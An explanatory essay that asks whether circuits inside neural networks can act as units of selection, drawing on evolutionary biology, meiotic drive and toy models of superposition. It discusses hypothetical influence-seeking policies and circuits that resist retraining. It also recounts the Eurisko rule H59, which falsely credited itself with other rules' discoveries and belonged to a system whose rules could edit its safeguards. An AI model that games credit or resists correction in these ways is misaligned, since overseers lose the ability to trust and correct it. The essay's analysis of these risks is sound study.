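# Superposition and distributed representations: can the parts of a neural network be units of selection?

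## What a unit of selection needs, and how a neural network stores what it learns

In evolutionary biology, a unit of selection is an entity whose differences from its rivals persist and affect how much of it there is later. Organisms and genes are the familiar examples, and biologists have argued for decades about whether groups, cells or species also qualify. A similar question has come up about artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI systems. A network starts as a large collection of random numbers, and training adjusts them until the network performs well on some task. During training, the network acquires internal parts that do different jobs. Could some of those parts spread at the expense of others, as genes do in a population, even when that harms the network as a whole?

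### The worry about influence-seeking patterns

The question comes from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which warned that machine learning can give rise to "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence. Organisms are examples, as are companies that care only about growth. Once such a pattern exists, it tends to gain influence and can come to dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate suppression holds it back.

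Influence here means more than persuasion. After a news article described it as persuasion, Carl Shulman explained in the comments under the essay that the danger comes from selection, because systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed, and so become more common if anyone produces them and nobody removes them. Christiano agreed.

This selection could happen at two levels. The first is the whole policy (a rule for choosing what to do in each situation). Training searches through policies and keeps those that score well. A policy that understands its circumstances and seeks influence would score well, because a good score is a way to get influence. The second level is the patterns inside a system. Christiano added in the discussion that the larger concern was influence-seeking that emerges through selection among these patterns, which requires parts that can become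 more influential relative to one another.

Holly Elmore's *Genes did misalignment first* makes the inner version more concrete. Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, suggests that a network might contain circuits that resist being rewritten during training. They would persist because of that resistance, and might become better at it over time. Elmore likens them to selfish genes, which spread even though they harm the organism that carries them, and expects them mainly where part of a network receives no updates or where disturbing it would raise the error. Elmore calls all this speculation, and Christiano's argument is also theoretical.

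### What biology asks of a unit of selection

The most widely used test comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who set it out in 1970. A population evolves by natural selection when three conditions hold:

1. **Variation.** Individuals differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
2. **Differential fitness.** Those differences affect how well individuals survive and reproduce.
3. **Heredity.** Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations.

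Some deer in a herd run faster than others, the faster ones escape more predators and leave more young, and their young tend to be fast too. This makes the deer a unit of selection in Lewontin's sense. Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, stresses that parents and offspring can come to resemble each other in any way, as long as they are more alike than two individuals picked at random from the population. Heredity in this broad sense includes copying and any other way an earlier state shapes a later one.

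Others have set stricter requirements for a unit of selection. Richard Dawkins argued in 1976 that only genes could be units of selection in sexual populations, because each organism is a temporary combination of genes that reproduction breaks up. Stephen Jay Gould replied that selection cannot act directly on a single gene, since whole organisms live or die. The philosopher David Hull found that the two sides were using one term for two roles. A *replicator* passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications. An *interactor* interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. When dark moths outlast pale ones in sooty woodland, the genes for colour are the replicators and the moths are the interactors, so each is a unit of selection in one of these two senses.

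The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) identifies two further questions mixed into the same debate: which entity benefits from selection, and which entity carries the resulting adaptations. Godfrey-Smith regards talk of an "ultimate beneficiary" as metaphor. There is good reason to leave it out of discussions of neural networks too, because although researchers can measure whether a circuit grows during training, nobody knows how to measure whether it benefits.

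By Hull's distinction, the whole network is the interactor, because the training program computes the error from the output that the network produces as a whole. The open question is whether anything smaller can be a replicator, or can at least have heredity of its own.

For that, one needs to know what counts as a copy. Godfrey-Smith's definition has two parts. Y is a replicate of X if and only if

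- X and Y are similar in the relevant respects, and
- X was causally involved in producing Y, in a way that is responsible for the similarity.

A photocopied page meets the copying requirement because, given the machine, what is on the original explains what is on the copy, even though the original does none of the copying. Thumbs reappear in every generation but don't meet the requirement, because the parent's thumb is not what makes the child's thumb resemble it.

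The definition also has a limit, which Godfrey-Smith explores through cases in which the causes of resemblance become more and more dispersed. Birdsong is a mild case. The song exists as sound, then as a neural structure in the young bird that hears it, then as sound again, and a change at either stage can pass to the next bird. With enough added stages, and more outside influences at each, no definite entity carries the variation any longer. The life cycle as a whole still transmits it, so there is heredity without replicators. Critics suspect something very similar of neural networks.

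Dawkins held that selection requires replicators, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). Godfrey-Smith holds that heredity is enough, and Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, drops the requirement of reproduction altogether.

### Weights, features and circuits

A neural network consists of layers of simple elements called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Weights, also called parameters, are the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. For example, a neuron with a weight of 0.8 on "red" and −0.5 on "round" responds most to red things that are not round. The numbers that neurons produce for a given input are their *activations*. Activations change with every input, but weights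 change only in training, so what the network learns is stored in its weights.

Training usually proceeds by *gradient descent*. A function called the loss, L, measures how badly the network does. For each weight, the training program works out how steeply the loss would rise if that weight alone increased a little, and then it moves the weight a small distance the other way:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ − α × (∂L/∂wᵢ)

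Here wᵢ is the i-th weight, ∂L/∂wᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to it, and α is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.80, its slope is 2, and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight moves to 0.78. All the weights, perhaps billions of them, move in the same step. Each new value is the old one plus a small change, so the network after a step closely resembles the network before it.

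People can rarely interpret individual weights, so researchers describe networks in larger pieces. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. For example, French text shifts the activations along one particular direction. A *circuit* is a set of features and the weights connecting them that carry out an identifiable computation. In an image classifier, a circuit might combine a feature for wheels with a feature for windows into a feature for cars.

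Features often don't have a neuron to themselves. In a *distributed representation*, the network stores each item across many neurons, and each neuron helps store many items. Suppose that neurons 1 and 2 fire for "cat", 1 and 3 for "dog", and 2 and 3 for "horse". No neuron stands for "dog" alone, and damage to any one neuron affects the representations of two animals.

In *superposition*, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, for instance 5,000 features in 1,000 neurons. That many directions cannot all be perpendicular, so a reading of one feature picks up traces of others. *Interference* is the unwanted effect of one feature or circuit on another that shares its dimensions or weights.

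Distributed representation and superposition are different, though people often treat them as the same thing, and the difference affects whether a part has a boundary. Suppose a network has two neurons and stores one feature along the direction (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). Both neurons serve both features, so the representation is fully distributed. But the two directions are perpendicular, so activity can change along one without changing along the other. A researcher who inspected one neuron at a time would miss the boundary between the features, but would find a clean one by looking along those two directions. Shared neurons alone therefore don't show that a feature lacks a boundary. In superposition, the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular and at least some of the features must overlap.

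### Two ways to read gradient descent as selection

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent as a selective force that amplifies error-reducing weight patterns and diminishes the rest, much as natural selection refines traits in a population. Comparisons like this have a mathematical basis, but it comes in two forms, each with a different unit of selection.

One form uses the *replicator equation*, the standard model of selection in evolutionary game theory. Imagine a population that contains several types:

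dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is type i's share of the population, and dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes. The fitness of type i is fᵢ, and f̄ is the average fitness, with each type weighted by its share. A type's share grows if its fitness is above average and shrinks if its fitness is below average. Suppose a common type has a share of 0.9 and a fitness of 1, and a rare type has a share of 0.1 and a fitness of 2. The average fitness is 1.1, so the rare type's share grows at a rate of 0.1 × (2 − 1.1) = 0.09, and the common type's share shrinks at the same rate. A type whose share is zero stays at zero, because the equation has no term for mutation. The equation requires only a list of types, each with a share and a fitness, so despite its name it does not require replicators in Hull's sense.

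Gradient learning can follow the replicator equation exactly, with reward in place of fitness. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) considers a mixture of policies in which each policy has an adjustable score, and the softmax function converts the scores into shares that add up to one. If training increases the average reward by following the natural gradient (a variant that corrects for how scores translate into shares), each share changes at a rate proportional to its current size times the difference between that policy's reward and the average. Under the ordinary gradient, the shares still concentrate on the best policies, but the ratios among equally good policies no longer stay constant, as they would under the replicator equation.

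So a single system, trained by gradients and without any copying, can contain parts that rise and fall exactly as types do in an evolving population. This is possible because each policy can be adjusted separately. *Pruning as Evolution* (2026) applies the equation to groups of parameters inside one network, using a group's influence in place of population size. Groups with above-average fitness gain influence, and the others lose it. This may be a good way to decide which weights to remove, but it is weaker evidence about what a network contains, because the groups have to be chosen before the equation is applied. The dispute is about whether the circuits of an ordinary network form such a list of groups, each with a share of influence that can change independently.

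The other form compares gradient descent with mutation and selection. Elmore cites Oly Sourbut, who worked out conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent are equivalent. In the simplest version, a parent whose genome is a list of continuous numbers produces one perfect copy and one slightly mutated copy. One of the two becomes the next parent, more likely the fitter one. Mutations are equally likely in every direction. If a mutation is small enough, its effect on fitness depends only on its component along the fitness gradient. The components perpendicular to the gradient don't affect the odds of selection, so they cancel out over many trials, and the average step is in the direction of the gradient. The argument assumes a fixed fitness function and vanishingly small mutations, and this version leaves out recombination, the shuffling of genes between parents.

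Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a similar result for neural networks. Their procedure mutates all the weights at once by adding a small random number to each. It always accepts a mutation that lowers the loss, and accepts one that raises the loss by ΔU with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the test is. In the limit of small mutations, the weights follow gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise, where σ² is the variance of the mutations. Simulations showed the correspondence at finite mutation sizes too, in both shallow and deep networks. The procedure uses a single network rather than a population.

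In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) objects that this acceptance rule comes from statistical physics and has no basis in population genetics. Grimmer models a large asexual population with continuous genotypes and follows small sub-populations within it. In this model, stochastic gradient descent, the common form that estimates the slope from random samples of data, faithfully simulates evolution if one adds the right amount of random drift. To leading order, the drift must have variance μ²I − (V′ − V), where μ²I is the variance that mutation supplies in every direction, V is the sub-population's current variance and V′ is its variance in the next generation. Several more elaborate training methods also qualify with the right drift, but the popular optimiser Adam needs a change to its momentum term as well. Ordinary training does not add this drift, so even on Grimmer's account it is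 similar to asexual evolution but does not faithfully simulate it.

These results are sound, but they do little to show that parts of a network can be units of selection. In each of them, the complete list of weights survives or fails as a whole. Grimmer's population is asexual, so the genome is inherited as one block, and a good mutation is kept or lost together with a bad one beside it. Sourbut also sketches a version with recombination, but there too each mutation is a small shift of the whole list. The equivalence therefore justifies describing selection among slightly different networks, but not among the circuits inside a network, because no circuit is tested by itself.

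A contest between whole networks scores each one only as a whole, but gradient descent computes a separate slope for every weight. This gives the worry some support, because parts of the network do get credit for success. However, the credit goes to individual weights, and nothing in the update rule ties together the weights that make up a circuit.

### The objection, premise by premise

The standard objection to selection inside a network runs as follows.

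1. Selection among the parts of a system requires parts that pass on their own structure separately from the rest.
2. Training works on one network. It alters the weights in place and makes no copies of any circuit.
3. A network spreads what it learns over shared, overlapping weights, so a step that changes one circuit changes others too.
4. Therefore no circuit has a structure of its own to pass on separately. (From 2 and 3.)
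5. Therefore the parts of a network are not units of selection, and influence-seeking patterns cannot spread inside it in the way that selfish genes spread in a population. (From 1 and 4.)

Premises 2 and 3 are separate claims, though people who make the objection tend to shift from one to the other. Premise 2 is about copying: there is one network and no population. Premise 3 is about boundaries: the circuits overlap. Either can be true without the other. The mixture of policies above has sharp boundaries but no copying. When a company runs a thousand copies of one trained model, there is copying, but the circuits still overlap. This copying multiplies every circuit equally, so none becomes more common relative to the others.

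The two complaints also call for different kinds of answer. Everyone agrees that plain gradient descent makes no copies of circuits, so the argument over copying is about premise 1, specifically whether selection needs copies or only heredity. Godfrey-Smith's definition does not settle it. A circuit after a training step is very similar to the same circuit before the step, and the earlier weights are responsible for the similarity, since each new weight is the old one plus a small change. But it is a stretch to call this the production of a second circuit, because it looks more like one circuit persisting. Persistence may be enough if selection requires only heredity, but not if it requires replicators.

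The argument over boundaries is about how particular networks store particular things, and experiments can answer it. Overlap is also a matter of degree, since two circuits may share most of their weights, a few, or none. Premise 3 is therefore the easier of the two to challenge. It is a claim about all networks, so even a few well-separated circuits would count against it, and the word "overlapping" doesn't specify how much overlap would prevent selection.

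Even if the objection were entirely correct, part of Christiano's argument would hold. Training would still favour any whole policy that scored well because it sought influence. The objection would refute the idea that parts of the network compete with one another, and that one part can gain more influence within the network than the training signal was meant to give it.

### Three questions for any candidate

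One can test the objection on a given part of a system, such as a gene, a circuit or a habit of reasoning, by asking three questions.

**Does the part have a boundary?** A part has a boundary if somebody can say what belongs to it and can change or remove it without changing the rest. A network's *modularity* is the degree to which it divides into such parts. The boundary can run between directions instead of neurons, as the example of the two perpendicular directions shows. It can also lie outside the weights. A *cognitive pattern* is a recurring way of reasoning or acting that researchers identify by what the model does, wherever the model stores it, so any boundary it has is in the model's behaviour.

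A unit of selection needs heredity, in the broad sense that its state carries over from one step to the next. If a part is stronger than its rivals now, it should tend to be stronger than them later, partly because of its present state. Gradient descent makes this likely for the network as a whole, because each step is small. But a single part could still lose its identity over many steps, as its function gradually moves from one set of weights to another.

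**Can it grow or shrink separately from the rest?** This depends on the circuits' *overlap*. When a training step strengthens one circuit, its overlap with another is the change in the second divided by the change in the first. Suppose the strength of circuit A is w₁ + w₂ and the strength of circuit B is w₂ + w₃. A step that raises w₁ and w₂ by 0.1 each strengthens A by 0.2 and B by 0.1, so the overlap is one half. If the overlap is zero, training can strengthen A without changing B. If it is one, B gains as much as A, so the step does not separate them. If it is negative, strengthening A weakens B.

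## Blending inheritance, selfish genes and Eurisko: what discrete units make possible

Most nineteenth-century biologists thought that heredity blends, so they faced a version of the overlap problem. If heredity blends, a child is halfway between its parents, as pink paint is halfway between red and white, and nothing in the mixture stays separate. Charles Darwin largely shared this view when he published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The debate that followed shows how much selection can do without discrete units of heredity, and what those units make possible.

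### Heredity without discrete units

The engineer Fleeming Jenkin, in a review titled *The Origin of Species* (1867), distinguished two kinds of variation. Some differences, such as longer legs than average, are so common that half the population shares them. Jenkin accepted that selection could act on these and make hares, for example, better adapted to the life they already lead. Other differences, such as six fingers on each hand, appear in a single individual. Jenkin called such a novelty a "sport" and argued that it could not transform a species, however useful it was.

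The argument is arithmetical. If ten thousand out of a million newborn animals survive to breed, a sport with twice the usual chance of surviving still has only one chance in fifty. If it does survive, it mates with an ordinary animal, and their young have on average half its advantage. The next generation has a quarter, and the advantage keeps halving until it is too small to matter, even if the sport has many descendants.

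Jenkin also argued that if every descendant kept the novelty at full strength, the descendants would "shortly supplant the old species entirely". He thought this contrary to ordinary experience, and not what Darwin's theory proposed. Darwin came to regard Jenkin's review as the most valuable critique of *The Origin of Species* he had ever read, according to *Fleeming Jenkin and The Origin of Species* (1994).

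In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher worked out what blending does to a whole population. Let x and y be the amounts by which two parents differ from the average in some inherited measurement, such as height. Under blending, their child differs from the average by ½(x + y). The variance, V, is the average of the squared differences, and it measures how much heritable variation the population contains. Among the children it is

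average of ¼(x² + 2xy + y²) = ¼(V + 0 + V) = ½V

The middle term averages zero if mating is random, because tall animals then pair with short ones as often as with tall ones. Half the variance therefore disappears in each generation, and after ten generations about a thousandth is left. Mating between similar animals only slows the loss. If mates' heights have a correlation of r, the fraction of variance left after each generation is ½(1 + r). Even a correlation of 0.5, about as high as between parent and child, leaves only 6% after ten generations.

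Charlesworth and Edwards (2018), in *A century of variance*, describe the consequences of blending as disastrous, because selection needs heritable differences to work on. To keep the variance steady, new mutations would have to replace the half that blending removes in every generation, so almost every individual would have to be a mutant in many characters.

Selection is still possible under blending inheritance. Children resemble their parents more than they resemble strangers, so Lewontin's requirement of heredity holds, and a high enough mutation rate would keep producing new differences for selection to act on. But blending prevents a rare variant from staying distinct long enough to take over.

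Godfrey-Smith makes a related point about culture. Some cultural items may be replicators, but there are no replicators where constant blending leaves no lineage to isolate. Suppose a dozen relatives teach a cook to make stew, and the cook mixes their methods. The result resembles all of their stews but is not a copy of any one of them.

A network in training has one parent, itself a step earlier, so no second parent dilutes what it has learned, and it doesn't blend in quite Fisher's sense. (Averaging the weights of two models would be a closer match.) The resemblance to blending is inside each weight. Thousands of training examples push the same number up or down, and the final value doesn't record which example caused which push. If several circuits use that weight, their histories mix in it too. A circuit could still form its own lineage, provided its earlier state remains a main cause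 of its later one.

### What Mendelian genes changed

Gregor Mendel had already found the alternative to blending in experiments on peas. He reported them in 1865, but biologists took little notice until 1900. When Mendel crossed purple-flowered with white-flowered plants, all the offspring had purple flowers. When he crossed those offspring with one another, about a quarter of the next generation had flowers as white as those of the original white plants. Each plant carries two copies of the gene for flower colour and passes on one of them, chosen at random and unaltered. The purple offspring of the first cross each carried a white copy, masked by the purple one.

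Discrete genes also preserve variance. Suppose a plant's height depends on one gene with two equally common versions, "tall" and "short", and each tall copy adds a centimetre. A quarter of the plants have no tall copies, half have one and a quarter have two, which gives a variance of ½. Random mating produces the same proportions again, so the variance stays at ½, whereas blending would have cut it to ¼.

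The proportions still change through selection, mutation and chance, but chance acts slowly. Fisher calculated that in a population of n breeding individuals, chance alone takes about 1.4n generations to halve the variance. For a million individuals that is 1.4 million generations, whereas blending halves it in one. This answers Jenkin's objection, because although a useful variant of a gene can still die out by accident while it is rare, if it survives, its hundredth carrier benefits from it as much as the first.

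### Spread-out effects and separate storage

Discrete genes do not produce discrete traits. Most traits are *polygenic*, meaning that many genes contribute to them. Human height depends on thousands of genetic variants, nearly all with tiny effects. *Pleiotropy*, in which one gene affects several traits, is also common. The sickle-cell variant of a haemoglobin gene changes the shape of red blood cells, which affects a person's risk of anaemia, pain, organ damage and malaria.

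The relation between genes and traits looks a lot like a distributed representation, because each trait depends on many genes and each gene contributes to many traits. Stephen Jay Gould used this point against Dawkins. He argued that selection could act on single genes only if an organism were a patchwork of separate contributions from each gene, and that bodies do not develop that way.

Yet geneticists routinely follow selection on single genes. They can do so because, although a gene's effects are spread out, the gene itself has a definite place on a chromosome, and the cell copies it accurately whatever its effects on the rest of the body. In sexual species, *recombination* also exchanges segments between paired chromosomes when the body makes eggs and sperm, so a gene is combined with different genes in each generation. Its effect in one body may depend heavily on those other genes, but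 its average effect over thousands of bodies influences whether it becomes more common. Godfrey-Smith notes that philosophers never agreed on whether such an average is a real causal power of the gene. However, the average only has to be favourable for the gene to spread.

Everything a network does depends on many weights, and every weight affects many things, but the same is true of genes, which are the standard example of replicators. An objection to treating parts of a network as replicators therefore has to show that the network stores nothing in a form that can persist and change separately.

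That depends on which part of a network corresponds to a gene. A single weight is the closest match in structure. It has a fixed place and a definite value, it contributes to many circuits, and every circuit depends on many weights. On this reading, a circuit is a trait like height, which can persist and be selected for without being a replicator.

But a weight has no rivals in the way a gene does. A version of a gene competes with the other versions that occupy the same place on other chromosomes, and it spreads by replacing them. A weight's position holds one number, and no population of alternative values exists alongside it. A single weight is also far too simple to be one of Christiano's "greedy" patterns, because it can get larger but cannot contain a strategy for gaining influence.

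A circuit might be complex enough, but something would have to hold its weights together. In a close biological parallel, some of the most successful selfish elements are groups of genes that work only if they stay together.

### How a gene can spread while harming its carriers

Most animals have two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, puts one of the two copies into each egg or sperm, and normally both copies have an equal chance. A *meiotic driver* is a genetic element that gets into more than half of the successful eggs or sperm, usually by killing or disabling those without it.

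The t haplotype of house mice, a variant of a large part of chromosome 17, is among the best-studied examples. When a male has one t chromosome and one ordinary one, 90% to 100% of his offspring inherit the t, according to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (2026). Females pass it on to the usual half.

Carrier males produce the two kinds of sperm in equal numbers, but the t sperm swim better. Several genes on the t chromosome make products that reach all the developing sperm and disrupt a protein that helps control their tails. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* (2023) explains that the ordinary sperm then move vigorously but make little progress. The t sperm also have an altered version of the protein, which stays inside them and partly restores their swimming. Biologists call this a poison–antidote system, with the shared products as the poison and the altered protein as the antidote.

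A short calculation shows when a driver can spread. Suppose that the population is stable, so that an average animal leaves two surviving offspring. The driver is rare, so nearly every carrier has one copy and mates with a non-carrier. Carriers have fitness 1 − s, where s is the cost of the driver, so each leaves 2(1 − s) offspring. Each of those offspring inherits the driver with probability k. One carrier is therefore followed by 2k(1 − s) carriers in the next generation, and the driver spreads if

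2k(1 − s) > 1

For an ordinary gene, k is 0.5 and the left side is 1 − s, so a gene that harms its carriers declines. If k is 0.9 and s is 0.4, the left side is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.08. The driver then becomes 8% more common each generation and doubles in about nine generations, even though its carriers leave 40% fewer offspring than other animals. Madgwick and Wolf (2021), in *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives*, write the same condition as (1 + e)(1 − s) > 1, where e is the transmission advantage and k = (1 + e)/2. Even a driver that reaches every offspring cannot spread from rarity if it cuts its carriers' number of offspring by half or more.

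The calculation is for a driver that works in both sexes. The t haplotype works only in males, so its k averages about 0.7 across the sexes. If it reduced every carrier's fitness by 40%, the result would be 2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.84, and it would die out. It can spread because it does the most harm to mice with two copies, which die or are sterile, and there are hardly any of those while it is rare. As it becomes common, more mice inherit two copies, and it stops spreading. Between none and about 30% of mice carry it, depending on the population.

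A driver of this kind also has to keep its parts together. If recombination separated the poison from the antidote, it could produce a chromosome that disables all of the male's sperm, including those that carry it. Geneticists call this a suicide chromosome, and *Novel patterns of expression and recruitment of new genes on the t-haplotype* (2022) cites it as the reason sperm killers are typically found where recombination is rare or absent. In the t haplotype, five inversions (stretches of DNA that run in the reverse direction) suppress recombination with the ordinary chromosome, so mice inherit about 40 million DNA letters as one block.

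Drivers also create selection against themselves. Most other genes in a carrier are passed on less when the carrier has fewer offspring, so a gene that blocks the driver can spread. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled selfish elements that gain by distorting a trait of the organism. In their model, a suppressor spreads whenever suppression harms the organism less than the distortion does, and stronger distorters generally disappear sooner. In fruit flies, a driver called Segregation Distorter is present in most populations worldwide but at frequencies below 10%. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (2025) attributes its failure to spread in one natural population to suppressors. Suppression doesn't always eliminate a driver, though; the t haplotype, for example, has lasted for more than two million years.

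### Elmore's comparison with training

Holly Elmore's essay applies this biology to neural networks and distinguishes two ways a model might interfere with its own training. In the first, the whole trained model has its own goals and acts to protect them, which Elmore compares to cancer, a cell lineage that escapes the body's control. In the second, circuits in the model resist being rewritten, which Elmore compares to meiotic drive.

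The essay describes fair meiosis as a system of government for genes. Because recombination keeps changing a gene's partners, a group of genes that gains at the organism's expense tends to break up. Over many generations, the most successful variants are mostly those that help build a good organism whichever other genes they are combined with. Elmore finds no direct analogue of recombination in gradient descent and considers this the biggest difference between training and meiosis.

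A commenter on the essay suggested that *dropout* might do part of the job. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, so no part of the network can rely on particular others being active. The commenter added that it might also make a self-protecting circuit more redundant and modular, which would make the problem worse. Elmore tentatively suggested the training task itself, as a fixed standard for checking performance, but could not quite make the analogy work.

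Ordinary training has no recombination. This partly supports the worry, because the same weights stay together throughout training and nothing routinely separates a harmful combination. But it also weakens the worry, because meiotic drive depends on sexual reproduction, in which two rival versions of a chromosome compete for places in the eggs or sperm. Training is closer to the asexual inheritance in Grimmer's model, where the whole genome passes on together and no gene can gain by excluding another. Selfish elements called "jumping genes" can multiply even in asexual organisms by inserting extra copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, but gradient descent has no comparable way of copying a circuit into another part of the network.

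In the invasion condition, a driver's spread depends on two factors, the number of offspring its carriers have (1 − s) and the share of those offspring that inherit it (k). A driver can therefore spread even if it reduces the number of offspring, as long as a large enough share inherit it. Plain gradient descent has only one factor, the effect on the loss, and a circuit that raises the loss tends to get weaker.

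To behave like a driver, a circuit would need a second way to persist or grow that did not depend on reducing the loss. Elmore's circuits that resist training, if they exist, would have one, for instance because updates did not reach them. A circuit that survives because removing it would raise the loss is a weaker parallel. It may be worse than some alternative that training never found, but it still persists because it helps keep the loss down.

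### Eurisko: a rule that took credit for others' discoveries

Eurisko, a computer program from the early 1980s, shows how selection among separate parts can go wrong even without sex or genes. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed it at Stanford to search for new ideas in fields such as mathematics, microchip design and a war game about fleets of ships. It used *heuristics*, rules of thumb that guided the search, and could create new ones, including heuristics for finding other heuristics.

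Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that stored each concept and each heuristic as a separate unit with dozens of labelled slots. One slot, called Worth, held a score for how valuable the unit was, and each unit's score could change independently. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* gives the example of the concept of an energy gun, which started with a Worth of 500. Simulated battles showed that ships could easily carry enough armour to protect themselves against the gun, and its score eventually fell to 100. Weapons that did well gained Worth.

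The program could also create altered versions of its heuristics. One heuristic, H12, had been used many times, so another heuristic proposed making it more general. The program created a variant by replacing an "and" in H12's conditions with an "or". The variant seemed relevant far more often than H12 but was never more useful, so the program deleted it. It then wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, and permanently kept one, along with a modified version of another.

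The trouble came from a heuristic called H59, one of the first that Eurisko produced. Its Worth quickly rose almost to the maximum of 999, and at first Lenat's team could not see why. They then found that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it received credit for work that other heuristics had done.

This kind of trick was hard to stop because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have altered any safeguard Lenat added there. He eventually put a small amount of code beyond their reach. Another fault corrected itself by luck. During an experiment Lenat called ill-advised, Eurisko produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible, and this heuristic, itself machine-made, was among the first the program deleted.

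H59 passes all three tests for a candidate unit. It had a boundary, since the program could store or delete it separately from other rules. It persisted, and its score could rise while others stayed the same. It did not need to copy itself to gain, which counts against the claim that parts must replicate before one can gain at the expense of the whole. But it gained only a higher score, and Lenat discovered the problem by investigating why the score was so high. The case doesn't show that a whole population of such rules would have taken over the program.

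Eurisko assigned credit using a written record of the source of each discovery, and a rule could add a false entry. Gradient descent uses no such record. It computes credit from the slope of the loss, so a circuit with no effect on the output gets no credit for a good result. The training program is also normally outside the network's reach, as Lenat's protected code was outside the reach of the heuristics.

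Overlap is the closest thing in a network to H59's undeserved credit, because a training step that strengthens one circuit for good reason can also strengthen another that contributed nothing. This benefit is limited because the slope of a shared weight reflects everything the weight does. If the second circuit starts to cause errors, those errors push the weight back.

### Which of these conditions a network's weights meet

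Individual weights meet several of the conditions that make genes and Eurisko's rules clear units. Each weight is a separate number that mostly keeps its value from one step to the next, and each has its own gradient, so it can grow while others shrink. Unlike genes, weights have no rival versions and make no copies. They also have no second route to success, as a driver does, and no score they can edit, as H59 did.

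A circuit persists as its weights do, but it isn't necessarily as separate from other circuits as one weight is from another. Its weights are linked a little like the genes in the t haplotype. Suppose a signal passes through a weight a and then a weight b, so that the output is a × b times the input. The slope for a is then proportional to b, and the slope for b is proportional to a. If training raises one of them above zero, the other responds more strongly to training, and the two tend to grow together. But this link holds only while both weights serve the same purpose. If other circuits also use a, training adjusts it for them too, and how far the circuit can grow by itself depends on how much the adjustments for the different circuits agree.

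## Toy models of superposition: what shared weights do to a single circuit

Nobody has a complete list of the circuits in a large network, so it is hard to measure how far the adjustments for different circuits agree. Researchers can get closer to measuring this with toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data whose features the researchers choose. The best-known ones come from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic worked out when a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

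### Storing many features in few dimensions

Each input is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, one for each feature. A feature is absent, with a value of zero, with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. S is the *sparsity*. The network has to compress the list into m numbers, fewer than n, and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns. Column Wᵢ is the direction in which the network stores feature i. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with the same column, adds an adjustable number bᵢ, and applies the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

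L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over inputs and features

Without the ReLU, the best a network with m dimensions can do is store the m most important features and drop the rest. One test used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. With the ReLU, the network still kept only the top five when every feature was always present. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap, and the less important features overlapped first.

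The simplest case is two features in one dimension, stored as +1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The network reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). When only one is present, both readings are exact, because the ReLU turns the unwanted negative reading into zero. The readings are wrong only when both are present, because the features then partly or wholly cancel. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate the expected error for features that are either 0 or 1 and present independently with probability p. The error is 2p² if the features share the dimension and p if only one is stored. If each feature is present 5% of the time, sharing cuts the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

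The change to superposition is abrupt. Elhage and colleagues trained many networks with two features and one dimension, varying how often the features appeared and how important the second one was. Each network either left out the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or gave it the whole dimension, with sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. The loss of each arrangement changes smoothly, but when a different arrangement becomes the best one, the best weights change suddenly.

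With more dimensions, the directions form regular shapes. Three features in a plane form a triangle, five form a pentagon, and four in three dimensions form a tetrahedron. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, many features fell into small groups with shapes like these, each group perpendicular to the others. These features interfered only with others in their own group.

A further experiment varied how often one of the five features in a pentagon appeared. When it appeared more often than the other four, their directions moved away from it, and when it appeared less often, they moved closer. Once it was rare enough, it shrank to zero and the other four formed two opposite pairs. Features in this model therefore compete for room, and one can disappear while others remain, although nothing copies them. Elhage and colleagues caution that these tidy shapes may occur only in toy models.

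### Composition and superposition

Olah (2023) points out in *Distributed Representations* that people use the word "distributed" for two different ways of storing things. Suppose a network has to represent objects in four colours and four shapes, using neurons that are either on or off. It needs 16 neurons if each one stands for a combination of colour and shape, but only eight if each one stands for a single colour or a single shape. In the second scheme, which Olah calls *composition*, a red square turns on the neurons for "red" and "square". The object's representation is distributed across two neurons, but each neuron has a clear meaning.

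The network could also give each of the 16 objects its own pattern across four neurons, just as four binary digits can represent 16 numbers. This is the most extreme form of superposition. Each neuron is on for half of the objects, no neuron stands for "red", and the network cannot represent a red square and a blue circle at once.

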